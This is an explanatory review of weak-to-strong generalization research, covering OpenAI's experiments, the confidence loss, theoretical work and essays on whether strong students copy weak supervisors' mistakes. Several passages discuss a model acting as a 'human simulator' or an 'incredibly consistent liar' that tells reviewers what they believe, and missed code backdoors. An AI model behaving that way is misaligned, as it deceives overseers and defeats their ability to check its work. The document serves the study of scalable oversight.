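The experiment still differs from the superhuman case. People chose ImageNet's categories, and many of them are visible in the pictures, so a model that learns from pictures will probably group them much as people do. A superhuman model may not represent the difference between secure and insecure code as clearly. The ViT-B/8 student also recovered a smaller share of its performance gap than the ResNet-50 student, although it gained more points. Two students and one dataset are too few to establish a trend, and the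 authors call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Varying the amount of pretraining

Researchers can also vary how much pretraining a student has had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two open models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a linear layer on top of each copy for reward modeling, with labels from a model of about a billion parameters. One dataset was about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness.

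Students trained from the copies saved earliest in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's, did not beat their supervisors. Students from later copies did better, until performance leveled off and fluctuated. A linear probe's accuracy on a saved copy was a better predictor of weak-to-strong performance than the model's pretraining loss. So the students seemed to benefit most once pretraining had made the relevant concept easy to read from their activations.

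This doesn't distinguish leakage from understanding, because more pretraining gives a model both more human answers and better concepts. The mathematical part of the work helps more, because its simplified pretraining data contain no answers.

Yao and colleagues represent the correct concept as a direction in *d*-dimensional space. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the correct one, which is almost zero when *d* is large. Building on an earlier result, they show that a student starting there makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. They model pretraining as finding the strongest pattern in unlabeled data. If that pattern correlates strongly enough with the correct concept, the student starts close enough for training on weak labels to bring it closer. The supervisor's bias limits how close it can get.

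In this model, the student needs pretraining data whose structure matches the task, but the data doesn't have to contain the answers. This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, as long as the structure relevant to a task like code security is also prominent in the data. The proof relies on strong simplifications. Yao and colleagues note that, under other theoretical assumptions, a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining.

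### When weak labels made the model worse

The chess result is more troubling. The experimenters wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to the position, in the same notation as the games in the models' pretraining data. A model could therefore predict the next move without finetuning, and larger models did so more accurately.

In chess, some strong students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors scored below models of the same size with no finetuning. Training on the weak labels had made these students worse at choosing moves instead of bringing out what they knew.

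PGR can be positive even when training on weak labels makes the strong model worse, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with its own earlier performance. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the strong model solves 45% before finetuning. If it solves 35% after training on weak labels, its PGR is 25%, which looks like modest success even though the training lowered its score by 10 points.

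*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes one way this could happen. In its simplified network, the student has already learned a difficult, general ability from varied pretraining tasks, and the teacher adds an easier, specialized one. Too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget the difficult ability. OpenAI trained its chess students on the weak labels for five epochs without early stopping, so forgetting is a plausible but unproven explanation.

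Whatever the cause, the zero-shot score is an important comparison for anyone who wants to train a model on weak labels. If the model already does better without them, its developers probably shouldn't use them.

### Bringing out knowledge without labels

Zero-shot prompting is the simplest way to elicit knowledge without labels, but it relies on the model understanding the request and answering as well as it can. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, had worked on other methods for discovering latent knowledge before the weak-to-strong project.

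Burns and colleagues suggest several properties that could help developers recognize the right answers without a list of them. The concept developers want to bring out should already be natural to the model, so that training doesn't have to change the model much. The model's answers should also be consistent. For example, if it labels a payment program as containing a backdoor, it shouldn't also label the program safe to run.

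Generative finetuning, which helped the ChatGPT reward models, uses the first of these ideas. Earlier research found that a language model trained on unlabeled online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive or negative.

Leike proposes a broader set of consistency checks, comparing a model's claims with its answers to rephrased questions, the laws of logic and probability, and what researchers know about its internal workings. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". He hopes that with enough checks, lying consistently would require more ability than the model has. But a model that always reported what its reviewers believe would also pass many of the checks, while repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

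### Is the best human work a ceiling?

The November 2025 essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* draws a stronger conclusion from the idea that weak labels only elicit what is already there. According to the essay, finetuning pushes the student toward the closest thing to the desired behavior in its pretraining data. If so, the method's best possible performance should be roughly the best in that data, which in many areas means top human performance, and the student should generalize correctly only to cases the data cover.

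The essayist allows that weak labels might still bring out some superhuman performance. Transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, have tendencies that don't come from human text, and ChatGPT can give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before. But this performance would depend on what the essayist calls the network's "alien" tendencies, so people would have less reason to expect the results to match human intentions.

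The ceiling is probably less firm than it sounds, even for models that learn only from human examples. Goel and colleagues cite 2024 research on chess models that outperformed the players whose games they were trained on. A model that learns from many players can combine their strengths and avoid some of their mistakes. The DINO experiment also doesn't easily fit the simplest version of the argument, since the pretraining data contained no examples of anyone classifying pictures.

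Reinforcement learning is a bigger challenge to the idea that a model's abilities stop at the best human work. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, letting them try many solutions and reinforcing the ones that work. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, is a well-known example. A model trained this way could discover a method that doesn't appear in its pretraining data, and so go beyond that limit.

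Weak labels might still fail to elicit those abilities. If finetuning works by pushing the student toward familiar human behavior, it is most likely to miss skills that no human has shown. Burns and colleagues expect the same difficulty with latent knowledge, so reinforcement learning weakens the claim about what the student can know more than the claim about what weak labels can elicit.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) offers narrow evidence that reinforcement learning can also make some of a model's latent knowledge easier to reach. The researchers trained a model to reason in writing before it answers, then tested it on knowledge they had held out of that training. This risked a different kind of leakage, because the model could mention the held-out facts in its reasoning during training and be rewarded for it. To prevent this, they used separate prompt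 prefixes for the training and test material, so that the reasoning about one didn't include the other. The model still improved on the held-out material, though this wasn't a test of weak labels.

A more direct test would use reinforcement learning to teach a student a skill beyond anything in its pretraining text, then train it on labels from a supervisor without that skill. Burns and colleagues' language models had only been pretrained. The test would also need a task with checkable answers, such as chess, to show whether the method had worked. Leike says that using the method where no such answers exist means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", which he is not a fan of.

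## Does the strong model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Imitation of weak errors occurs when a student model that could already answer correctly instead learns to predict its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

Random mistakes don't pose this danger because they follow no pattern the student could learn. But if the reviewer of the payment code approves every program with neat comments, safe or not, the student can learn that rule and apply it to programs she has never seen.

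Theoretical work by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2022) described the extreme case of copying a supervisor's mistakes as a "human simulator", a model that outputs what a person would say instead of its own best judgment. Training favors the simulator over a model that reports the truth, because predicting the reviewer's verdict earns a perfect score, while reporting the truth loses marks whenever the reviewer is wrong.

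Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited training data, naive finetuning on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their positive results therefore depend on limited data and short training. They trained for two epochs (full passes through the data) on the language tasks and one on reward modeling. EleutherAI similarly points out that the effect depends on the student not being too good at its own training objective.

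### What happens during training

In OpenAI's experiments, the student models' accuracy on new test questions sometimes began to fall before they had seen the whole training set once, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain the decline. The students seem to have been learning the supervisor's general pattern of errors. This kind of overfitting differs from the ordinary kind, in which a model memorizes accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

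When the student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch.

To measure the damage from copying the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student scored best on the correct answers. In reward modeling, this typically raised PGR by around 5 percentage points, a large gain given how little naive finetuning recovers there. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, a rule developers could use in practice.

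The gains from early stopping may be slightly too large, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate performance. They also leave out any copying that begins before the student's performance peaks, since stopping early can't prevent it. A student could be copying some of its supervisor's mistakes from the start.

### How often student and supervisor agree

A more direct measure of copying is student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 82% of the time, the two give the same wrong answer on at least 22% of the questions.

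Burns and colleagues found that, under naive finetuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for the language tasks, chess and reward modeling, and for every model size. They take this as a sign that students copy some of their supervisors' errors.

A LessWrong commenter used the paper's plots to estimate how much of the student's remaining error comes from copying. The commenter took a language task on which the supervisor scored about 60%:

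- When the supervisor was right, the student agreed about 90% of the time. It was therefore wrong on its own account on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions.
- When the supervisor was wrong, the student agreed about 70% of the time, a middling figure because this depends heavily on the student's size. That gives 70% of 40%, or 28% of all questions.

By these rough numbers, the student is wrong 34% of the time, and the commenter attributes 28 of those 34 percentage points to overfitting to the supervisor.

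The rate at which the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answers is better read as an upper limit on copying. The language tasks have only two possible answers, so if both models are wrong, they must give the same answer. Some of those questions may be hard enough that the student would have missed them even after training on correct labels. A fair estimate would subtract the mistakes that the strong ceiling (the strong model trained on correct labels) shares with the supervisor. Chess gives cleaner evidence because a position usually allows many wrong moves, so two models are less likely to choose the same one by chance.

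### Larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to learn its supervisor's quirks. Agreement fell most with size on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

This is consistent with the finding that overfitting was worst when the gap between supervisor and student was large. A large student starts out much more accurate than a small supervisor, so it has more accuracy to lose as it fits the supervisor's labels. It can lose some of that advantage and still share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student would.

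The paper's tentative explanation is that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with fairly little finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, also found such copying surprisingly difficult, even for models with enough capacity.

A commenter on the LessWrong question-and-answer post, who hadn't read the paper, offered another explanation. They cited a study that found finetuning a model for chat mostly changes stylistic words, such as discourse markers and safety disclaimers. If finetuning barely changes a model's core abilities, it might not be able to turn GPT-4 into GPT-2. This explanation doesn't fit these experiments very well, because on the language tasks OpenAI replaced the strong model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, so there was no style to adjust.

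According to the post, students may have beaten their supervisors only because they couldn't simulate the supervisors' labels and fell back on predicting the truth.

Some of the paper's failed experiments complicate that reading. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students simulated the labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to keep a model from fitting its data too closely, didn't significantly improve results either. Making imitation harder is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, perhaps because it also makes it harder for the student to learn what the supervisor gets right.

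### Changing the kind of mistake

Appendix E of the paper tests how much the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters by controlling that pattern directly, which isn't possible with real small models as supervisors.

For the simplest one, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representation of the SciQ science questions. The weak supervisors could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features of the representation, while the student could use all of them and so could compute anything a supervisor could. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

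| Supervisor's errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The student can predict them perfectly | Little improvement on the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random label flips at the same error rate | Accuracy substantially above that of the labels |
| The 300-feature supervisor's errors plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the 300-feature supervisor without the flips |

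The last row is the most informative. The student removed the random noise and kept the systematic mistakes.

Next they returned to finetuning language models and compared six sets of labels, all with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model as usual. They made the others by flipping the correct labels on random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied greatly between the sets.

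The type of error also affected how the student's performance changed during training. When a real weak model supplied the labels, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When the labels were wrong on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, it began copying the errors much sooner. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout. Burns and colleagues warn that it is easy to pick errors that make the method look good, such as random ones, and that these are a poor model of human mistakes.

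In the harshest test, every prompt ended with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", with the weak supervisor's verdict filled in. The student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating that verdict. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the auxiliary confidence loss, which reduces copying in other experiments, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

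The question-and-answer post describes this test as somewhat artificial and mentions that a better one was in progress. The test is artificial because it gives the student the supervisor's opinion, which a future model would have to work out for itself. But it does show that ordinary training leads a student to imitate its supervisor when imitation is easy, even when the student could give better answers.

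### Why this doesn't reassure people about future models

Larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues doubt that this encouraging finding will carry over to human supervisors. They list this problem, which they call imitation saliency, first among the remaining differences between their experiments and the real case. Their strong models had no particular reason to learn how a smaller language model goes wrong. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text, so they may already be able to predict what a human reviewer would say.

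A GPT-4-sized student supervised by a small model may therefore face an easier version of the problem than a superhuman model supervised by a person. Burns and colleagues say this may inflate their results. They expect that if two students are equally good at the task, the one better at imitating its supervisor's labels will generalize worse.

The November 2025 essay raises a similar concern about the text that future models learn from. If finetuning pushes a student toward the closest thing it saw in pretraining, that thing needs to be helpful and honest human work. If GPT-4's pretraining data had included a lot of text written by the GPT-2 model that later supervised it, GPT-4 could have learned to sound like GPT-2. Human supervisors are already in this position, since pretraining data are full of people's opinions, including their confident mistakes.

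The essayist also points to classrooms, where pupils often learn to "guess the teacher's password", giving the expected answer without understanding it. This doesn't seem to require a huge gap in ability between pupil and teacher.

None of this proves that a model will imitate people just because it can. A superhuman model might clearly represent both "what the reviewer would say" and "whether this code is safe". But the reviewer's labels fit the first better than the second, and the paper's experiments give no evidence of what happens when both are equally easy to learn.

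### When copying a mistake costs the student something

Theorists have tried to work out when a student will correct a weak supervisor's mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a weak model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input, so its labels can't be treated as correct labels plus random noise that averages out.

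Their explanation relies on the student treating similar cases alike. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves one unsafe program but correctly rejects nine others that closely resemble it. If the student treats all ten alike, it can match her one mistake only by approving them all, which contradicts nine of her labels. Rejecting all ten contradicts only one, so the student scores better against her labels by not copying her mistake.

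The formal condition is called expansion. Let *B* be the examples that the supervisor gets wrong and *A* the similar kind that it gets right. Let *N(U)* be the neighbors of a group of examples *U*, such as fluent paraphrases of a text or points that lie close together in the model's representation. The data satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion if every group *U* within *B* that makes up more than a share *q* of it satisfies

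P(*N(U)* | *A*) > *c* · P(*U* | *B*)

With *c* = 3 and *q* = 10%, for example, any group containing 20% of the examples the supervisor mislabels must neighbor more than 60% of those it labels correctly. The student must also usually give an example the same label as its neighbors. Lang and colleagues prove bounds on the student's true error under conditions like these. Unlike some earlier theorists, they require this consistency only on average, so the student's labels may still be very inconsistent in places.

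Their example shows that the result depends heavily on the student. Suppose two crude rules label any document containing "incredible" as positive and any document containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce these labels exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, and learn nothing else. A student built on a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rules, and can also judge documents that contain neither word.

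An older bound from the literature on weak labels is too loose to predict this improvement. In a simplified version of the example, if the labels are wrong with probability α, the bound says the student's error on the labeled documents is at most 4α(1 − α). For labels that are wrong 20% of the time, that limit is 64%.

Lang and colleagues show that researchers can check expansion on a finite sample, and they found evidence for it in real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope. If the reviewer approves all ten of the similar unsafe programs, however, there are no correctly labeled neighbors, so nothing discourages the student from copying her mistakes. Supervisors of superhuman models are likely to have blind spots of this kind.

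*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reaches a related conclusion from a different direction. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the student's improvement to its disagreement with its teacher. The simplest case, with squared error, has a geometric picture. Think of every possible set of answers as a point in space. The student can reach only some of the points, and the truth is one of them, but the supervisor's answers are not. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the reachable points form a convex region, one without dents or holes, then

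student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the disagreement left after training is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Researchers can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, so they could use it to predict the gain. But if the student can reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, the disagreement shrinks to zero and so does the guaranteed gain. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers the same relationship for other training objectives.

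*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds an example from ridge regression, which fits a straight-line model to data with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is too weak, the model fits noise in the data. The student's own penalty can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too weak, giving the student a lower test error. The student can also do better if its penalty better matches the shape of the true solution.

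In all of this work, the student improves because its representation, a penalty or its tendency to give similar inputs similar answers stops it from fitting the labels exactly. None of the results guarantees that these factors will still prevent an exact fit in more capable students.

### Coin flips and unlimited labels

The November 2025 essay is about what happens when the student is so capable that nothing stops it from copying its supervisor. The essayist starts from an intuition about Bayesian reasoning, in which a learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. If the strong model can consider every hypothesis the weak model can, and more, then with enough data it should learn to imitate the weak model.

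The essayist answers that a strong model can have all the weak model's hypotheses and still be unable to imitate it. For example, a weak model might believe equally in two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If someone generates training data by asking the weak model for one flip at a time, they get a mixture such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. To imitate this data, the strong model needs a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, which it isn't guaranteed to have.

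The essayist compares copying a supervisor to emulating an old video game console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the original. A student may likewise have to be far stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly. Until then, the student is like someone who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences, and so learns from a mostly corrected text.

One reader questioned the example. The weak model believes the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so it never expects a mixed sequence. The reader asked why a student learning to imitate it should need a hypothesis that does.

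The objection is fair to the example as written, and the essayist conceded that the example was poorly chosen. The flips stand for independent requests to a language model. The essayist then gave a better example, in which 10% of the weak teacher's answers are misaligned and 90% are aligned. A student that can represent the exact 90–10 mixture should learn to reproduce it. A student that can represent only an "aligned" and a "misaligned" hypothesis will learn the "aligned" one, because it fits the data better.

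Some arithmetic shows why this protection wears off. Suppose the student has an "aligned" hypothesis, under which 99% of answers are aligned, and a "mixture" hypothesis, under which 90% are. It starts with odds of a million to one against the mixture. If 90% of the teacher's answers are aligned, the odds change as follows.

| Answers seen | How much better the mixture fits the data | Odds of mixture to aligned |
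|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 4 times | About 1 to 240,000 |
| 100 | About 1.9 million times | About 2 to 1 |
| 200 | About 3.6 trillion times | More than 3 million to 1 |

A strong initial preference for good behavior delays imitation but doesn't prevent it, unless the student assigns the mixture zero probability. This is what the essayist means by mimicry in the limit, and it is the Bayesian counterpart of the paper's statement that unlimited weak labels should lead to a PGR of zero. The Bayesian model doesn't show how quickly a real network would reach that point, and the essayist thinks it probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

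### Limiting how much the supervisor can teach

The essayist proposes "virtual evidence" as a remedy. An ordinary Bayesian update treats an observation as certain, while a virtual update only shifts the odds. Doubling the odds, for example, moves a claim from 2 to 1 (a probability of two thirds) to 4 to 1 (four fifths). The student can then learn statistical patterns from the weak model's answers without becoming sure of any single answer.

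Softer updates alone would only slow the imitation, because enough small updates can add up to the same result. The essayist therefore proposes limiting the weak model's total influence, so that each additional label counts for less and the labels' combined effect never exceeds a fixed amount.

In the example above, suppose the developers cap the total weight of the weak model's labels at 50 full answers, however many labels they generate. The mixture hypothesis would then gain a factor of only about 1,400 on average, and the student would still favor the aligned hypothesis over it by roughly 700 to 1. Fifty answers would be more than enough for the student to reject the misaligned hypothesis, which fits the data far worse.

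The limit is hard to choose. It worked here because the example specified the student's starting beliefs, which nobody knows for a real model. Stopping training early is a crude version of this idea because it also limits how much the labels can change the student. The OpenAI experiments suggest that this helps, but they used the correct answers to find the best stopping point. The essayist admits having no exact measure of a label's "influence" and says the proposal offers no additional hope for superhuman performance.

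The essayist also recommends giving the most weight to the labels most likely to be right. Burns and colleagues had tried a simple version of this, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Weighting the labels gradually, instead of discarding the rest, might work better.

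### Learning the mistakes on purpose

The commenter who wanted the student to write test cases for its supervisor took the opposite approach to imitation, proposing that the student become very good at predicting the supervisor's mistakes so that it can disregard them.

The student would find out where it was unsure how the supervisor thinks by reasoning through the same case many times, predicting both the supervisor's label and the correct one, and looking for lines of reasoning that contradict each other. It would rank these contradictions by how many of its predicted correct answers would change if it resolved them, and test the top-ranked ones first. The commenter compared this to the common practice of training a classifier on extra examples near the boundary between two categories, where each label is most informative, and expected a model as capable as GPT-4 to manage it on many tasks.

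The reply warned of a valley in which a student might do worse as it got better at predicting its supervisor. The student would improve again only once it had also learned how far the supervisor would want it to trust its own judgment.

In an Appendix E experiment close to the bottom of that valley, the prompt included the supervisor's verdict, so the student could predict the supervisor perfectly, and almost all the gain disappeared. The commenter would answer that those students made only one prediction, while the proposed student makes two and acts on the one about the truth.

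The supervisor's labels can train that second prediction only on cases simple enough for the supervisor to get right. On harder cases, when the student disagrees with the supervisor, it has to judge for itself which of them is wrong. Experiments could help by showing the student where the supervisor becomes unreliable, but they couldn't supply the right answers past that point.

### Mistakes that both models share

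A student can also share its supervisor's errors without copying them. The two models may have learned the same mistake separately, for instance from the same text. Better training on weak labels can't remove such a mistake, because the student never learned the right answer.

This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that students gained less when their mistakes resembled their supervisors'. More broadly, if capable models tend to fail on the same questions, using one to supervise another will catch fewer errors than you would expect from either model's accuracy.

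Shared mistakes also make failures harder to detect. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, describes the aim of weak-to-strong research as finding techniques that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does, then tracking whether those techniques fail as capabilities increase. One easy way to track this is to look for questions on which the weak and strong models disagree, but this misses mistakes they share.

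This may give human supervisors an advantage over small models. People and language models learn in very different ways, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of two models pretrained on the same data, as OpenAI's were. The advantage would shrink if models kept learning from human text that contains the same errors, or if developers relied on bootstrapping, with each model labeling data for the next. A mistake common to all the models could then pass down the whole chain uncorrected.

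## The auxiliary confidence loss and what its results show

Naive finetuning penalizes a student for every disagreement with its supervisor, including those where the student is right. The auxiliary confidence loss weakens that penalty by adding a second term that rewards the student for keeping its own answer. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the supervisor's intent without its mistakes, and the confidence loss was their most successful method on the language tasks.

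### The formula

In simplified notation, the loss on one training example is

loss = (1 − α) · CE(*s*, *w*) + α · CE(*s*, *h*)

If each language example is a yes-or-no question, the symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the student's current probability that the answer is yes.
- *w* is the weak label, meaning the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes.
- *h* is the student's "hardened" prediction, which is 1 if *s* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise.
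- α is the weight on the student's own prediction.
- CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty in classification. For a target *q*, it equals −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* equals *q*.

The two terms can be merged. Training on both is the same as training the student toward a single target:

target = (1 − α) · *w* + α · *h*

The weight α starts at 0, so at first the student learns only from the supervisor's labels. It rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, and then stays there. Without this warm-up, the loss would reinforce guesses the student made before learning the task from those labels.

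The idea behind the loss is older than the paper. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the loss's second term as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Burns and colleagues connect it to earlier methods for learning from unreliable labels.

### Two worked cases

Suppose α has reached 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, and the correct answer is yes in both of these cases.

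| | Supervisor wrong, student right | Supervisor right, student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak label | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Student's prediction | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Hardened prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Target under naive finetuning | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Target under the confidence loss | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225 |

When the supervisor is wrong, naive finetuning would move a correct student from 0.7 toward 0.2, while the confidence loss moves it toward 0.8. When the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, naive finetuning would correct the student, but the confidence loss moves it from 0.4 toward 0.225, making its error worse.

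At this weight, the student's hardened prediction outweighs the weak label on every example. The target is at least 0.75 when that prediction is yes and at most 0.25 when it is no, whatever the weak label. The weak label still affects how confident the student becomes, and what the student learns from one example changes its predictions on others. But weak labels are most likely to change the student's answers during the warm-up. A weak label of 0.9 outweighs a student's "no" only while α is below about 0.44, or for roughly the first 12% of training.

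Whether the loss helps overall depends on which model is right more often. Suppose that on 1,000 examples the supervisor is right 600 times and the student 750 times, and that they disagree on 350. Each example has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right in each disagreement. Given the totals, the student must be right in 250 of these cases and the supervisor in 100. The loss then protects the student's 250 correct answers but also reinforces its 100 mistakes. If the supervisor were more accurate, the loss would do more harm than good.

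In the same example, both models are wrong on 150 questions. On those questions, the loss makes the student more confident in its mistake, because its own prediction now counts as evidence for the wrong answer.

### The threshold

Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions come out as yes, rather than fixing it at 0.5.

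Setting the threshold so that half of each batch falls on either side stops the student from giving every example the same answer. If the student gave every example a probability of 0.6, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden them all to yes, and the loss would then reinforce that answer. With the batch split in half, the hardened labels depend on how the student ranks the examples against one another.

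The rule works because the experimenters had balanced the language datasets, so they knew that about half of the correct answers were yes. It is only approximately right for a small batch, though. A random batch of 32 examples typically contains two or three more of one answer than an even split, so a student that ranked every example perfectly would still get about 7% of its hardened predictions wrong.

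The assumption of evenly split classes matters more when the classes are uneven. If 5 in every 100 payment programs have a security hole, a rule that marks half of them unsafe would flag at least 45 sound programs. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the true share from the supervisor's predictions in such cases. But a supervisor who misses most security holes would also underestimate how common they are.

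They report that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but significantly improved results in a few settings. They also say it is practical only when there are few possible answers. Not all later papers keep it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the loss with a threshold, while *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses the class the student predicts.

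### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues tried simpler losses that only push the student's probability away from 0.5. These helped in early experiments with linear probes but generally did worse than the full confidence loss when the researchers finetuned the whole model. They also gave negative results when one answer was much more common than the other, or without the balancing step.

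Another version multiplied the two models' probabilities and rescaled the result to make the target. In the worked cases above, this gives targets of about 0.37 and 0.86. Both favor the supervisor's answer, because the supervisor was the more confident model each time, but that answer is correct only in the second case. This version consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main loss. Its one practical advantage is that it treats each example separately, so it needs no assumption about how the answers divide within a batch. Burns and colleagues thought it might be adaptable to tasks where the model generates text.

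The comparison suggests that, in these experiments, trusting the student helped even when the supervisor was more confident. But Burns and colleagues didn't fully tune every method, so some of the versions that did worse might improve with more tuning.

### Results on the language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% with naive finetuning to nearly 80%. The improvement was smaller with a GPT-2-level supervisor, from about 50% to nearly 80%.

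For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. This fits the arithmetic above, since a student only a little larger than its supervisor has fewer correct answers for the loss to preserve. The largest students also trained with a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so some of their extra gain may come from the heavier weight. The method's appendix gives no reason for the increase.

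Results varied widely around the median. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly all of the strong model's performance, even with the smallest supervisors. On some, the loss did little or made performance worse. Burns and colleagues say this can happen when the gap between supervisor and student is small, or when a dataset shows inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on it even with correct labels. With inverse scaling, a larger student's own predictions are less reliable.

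The loss also made students agree with their supervisors significantly less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. The loss reduced overfitting too. When the gap between the models was large, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

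This is good evidence that the loss works as its designers intended, at least with errors made by small language models. It fails when copying is too easy. In the experiment that put the supervisor's verdict into the prompt, average PGR with the loss was below 5%. This is probably because the student learns during the warm-up to repeat the verdict, so the formula's second term then rewards it for confidence in the supervisor's mistakes.

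### Chess and reward modeling

The confidence loss was the best method only on the language tasks. Bootstrapping was best for chess, and generative finetuning was best for ChatGPT reward modeling. The paper's opening chart shows the best result from each setting side by side, so a reader could easily think one method produced all three.

The student model in the chart also varies by task. It is GPT-4 for the language task and chess, but a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modeling. The supervisor is GPT-2-level in all three.

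A chess position can have dozens of legal moves, so a rule that sorts predictions into two equal halves doesn't apply. Reward modeling has two possible answers, but the method failed there. Burns and colleagues leave open why weak supervision works so much worse on preferences than on the language benchmarks. A pretrained model may have no confident prediction of its own about which of two chat responses people will prefer, which would leave little for a confidence loss to strengthen.

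The payment company would want the loss to work on its reviewer's preferences, but the best evidence that the loss works comes from questions with settled answers.

### How the correct answers guided the method

The experimenters used correct answers to develop the loss, but held out GPT-4 and roughly half of the language tasks. According to an appendix, they tuned the methods' settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets.

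The main text charts the loss's results on eight "representative" language tasks, six of which, by the paper's numbering, come from the group used for tuning. An appendix shows all 22 tasks, and the headline figure of nearly 80% is the median across all of them. The loss worked best on GPT-4, which wasn't used for tuning, so ordinary overfitting to the test is unlikely to explain the result.

Holding out data guards against a method that works only on the examples used to design it, but the design stage still requires correct answers. Someone had to discover that 0.75 was a suitable weight, that a warm-up helped and that the simpler losses were worse. A company whose reviewers can't judge the final code has no score based on correct answers to guide these choices, and the confidence loss can lower performance as well as raise it.

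EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion from its own uneven results. It argues that people supervising superhuman models would need the equivalent of a validation set, with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision provides, to confirm that a model had generalized as desired. The company could build one from small programs that its reviewers can check, but it would still be assuming that what worked on those programs also works on the large ones.

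### "Close to GPT-3.5-level"

In the abstract, Burns and colleagues describe the main result as recovering "close to GPT-3.5-level performance" on language tasks, and they kept that wording in the peer-reviewed version. OpenAI's announcement uses the same phrase in its opening, but in the results section Burns and colleagues write that the student "typically performs somewhere between GPT‑3 and GPT‑3.5".

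The two statements are compatible if the typical student falls a little short of GPT-3.5. But the second covers a much wider range, and someone who read only the abstract would expect a better result. The more cautious statement is safer to repeat.

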